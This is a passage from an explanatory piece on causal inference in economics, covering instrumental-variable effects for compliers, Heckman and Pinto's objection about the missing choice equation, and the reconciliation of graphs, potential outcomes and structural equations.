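Which side is right depends on the decision. If the first city wants to extend its grant offer to every school leaver, it doesn't need a model, because the lottery already shows that the offer raises the share of people with well-paid jobs from 40% to 50%. The draft lottery is less helpful to a government with a volunteer army. It measures the effect on men who served because of their draft number, but volunteers are more like the always-takers. A researcher can also make the limits visible by reporting both the effect for compliers and the range of possible effects for the whole population. For the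 city's lottery, the effect is 25 percentage points and the range is −10 to 50.

### The missing choice equation

Heckman and Pinto also object that potential outcomes leave the choice of treatment unexplained. A researcher using an instrument lists several assumptions about T(0), T(1), Y(0) and Y(1), but never writes an equation for how people choose. They think the approach looks simple only because researchers who use it leave some assumptions unstated.

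For a single treatment this is partly a matter of presentation, because monotonicity and the threshold rule for choice are the same assumption. But thinking about how people choose can show that the assumption is false. Some economists use distance to the nearest college as an instrument for years of education, and Imbens notes that monotonicity is doubtful if the nearest college offers only two-year courses. Living near such a college may lead some people to study for two years instead of none, and others to study for two years instead of four.

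The charge is more serious in complicated models, such as the earlier one of a grant, a degree and a professional job. In 2014 Teppei Yamamoto proposed assumptions that identify, for compliers, the part of a degree's effect on pay that works through jobs. One is that, among compliers with the same education, the job a person would get is unrelated to the pay they would receive in any given job. Heckman and Pinto translate this assumption into structural equations and find that it requires a person's response to the grant to account for everything unobserved that affects both jobs and pay, although it looks like a modest extension of standard assumptions. There is little reason to expect people who respond to a grant in the same way to have the same ambition, health and family connections.

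The objection is much weaker in a randomized experiment where everyone takes the assigned treatment. The researcher knows how people came to be treated, so there is no treatment choice to model.

### Where opinion stands

In 2020 Imbens wrote that graphs were absent from most econometrics textbooks and had little influence on empirical economics, although he thought they deserved more. Newer textbooks teach graphs alongside potential outcomes. Cunningham's has a chapter on graphs followed by one on potential outcomes. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, by Victor Chernozhukov and four co-authors, teaches potential outcomes, structural equations and graphs together with machine learning.

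Researchers still disagree about whether the frameworks are equivalent. Gorbach and colleagues quote Pearl, who calls them "logically equivalent", and the psychologist Keith Markus, who accepts at most a weak equivalence. In practice the argument has become calmer. Carlos Cinelli, who has written with Pearl, wrote a 2025 survey with Imbens and other colleagues. They write out the same instrument in all three languages and describe each as more convenient in some settings.

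Wang and colleagues recommend using the languages in sequence. A researcher first defines the effect with potential outcomes, then states and examines the assumptions with a graph or structural equations, derives a formula for the effect, and chooses a statistical method to estimate it.

The structural equations in that sequence are mostly of Pearl's kind, without a theory of what people want or how markets clear. Gorbach and colleagues mention Heckman and Pinto's framework only in a list of approaches they don't discuss. So far, researchers have mainly reconciled graphs with potential outcomes and have made little use of economists' models of choice.
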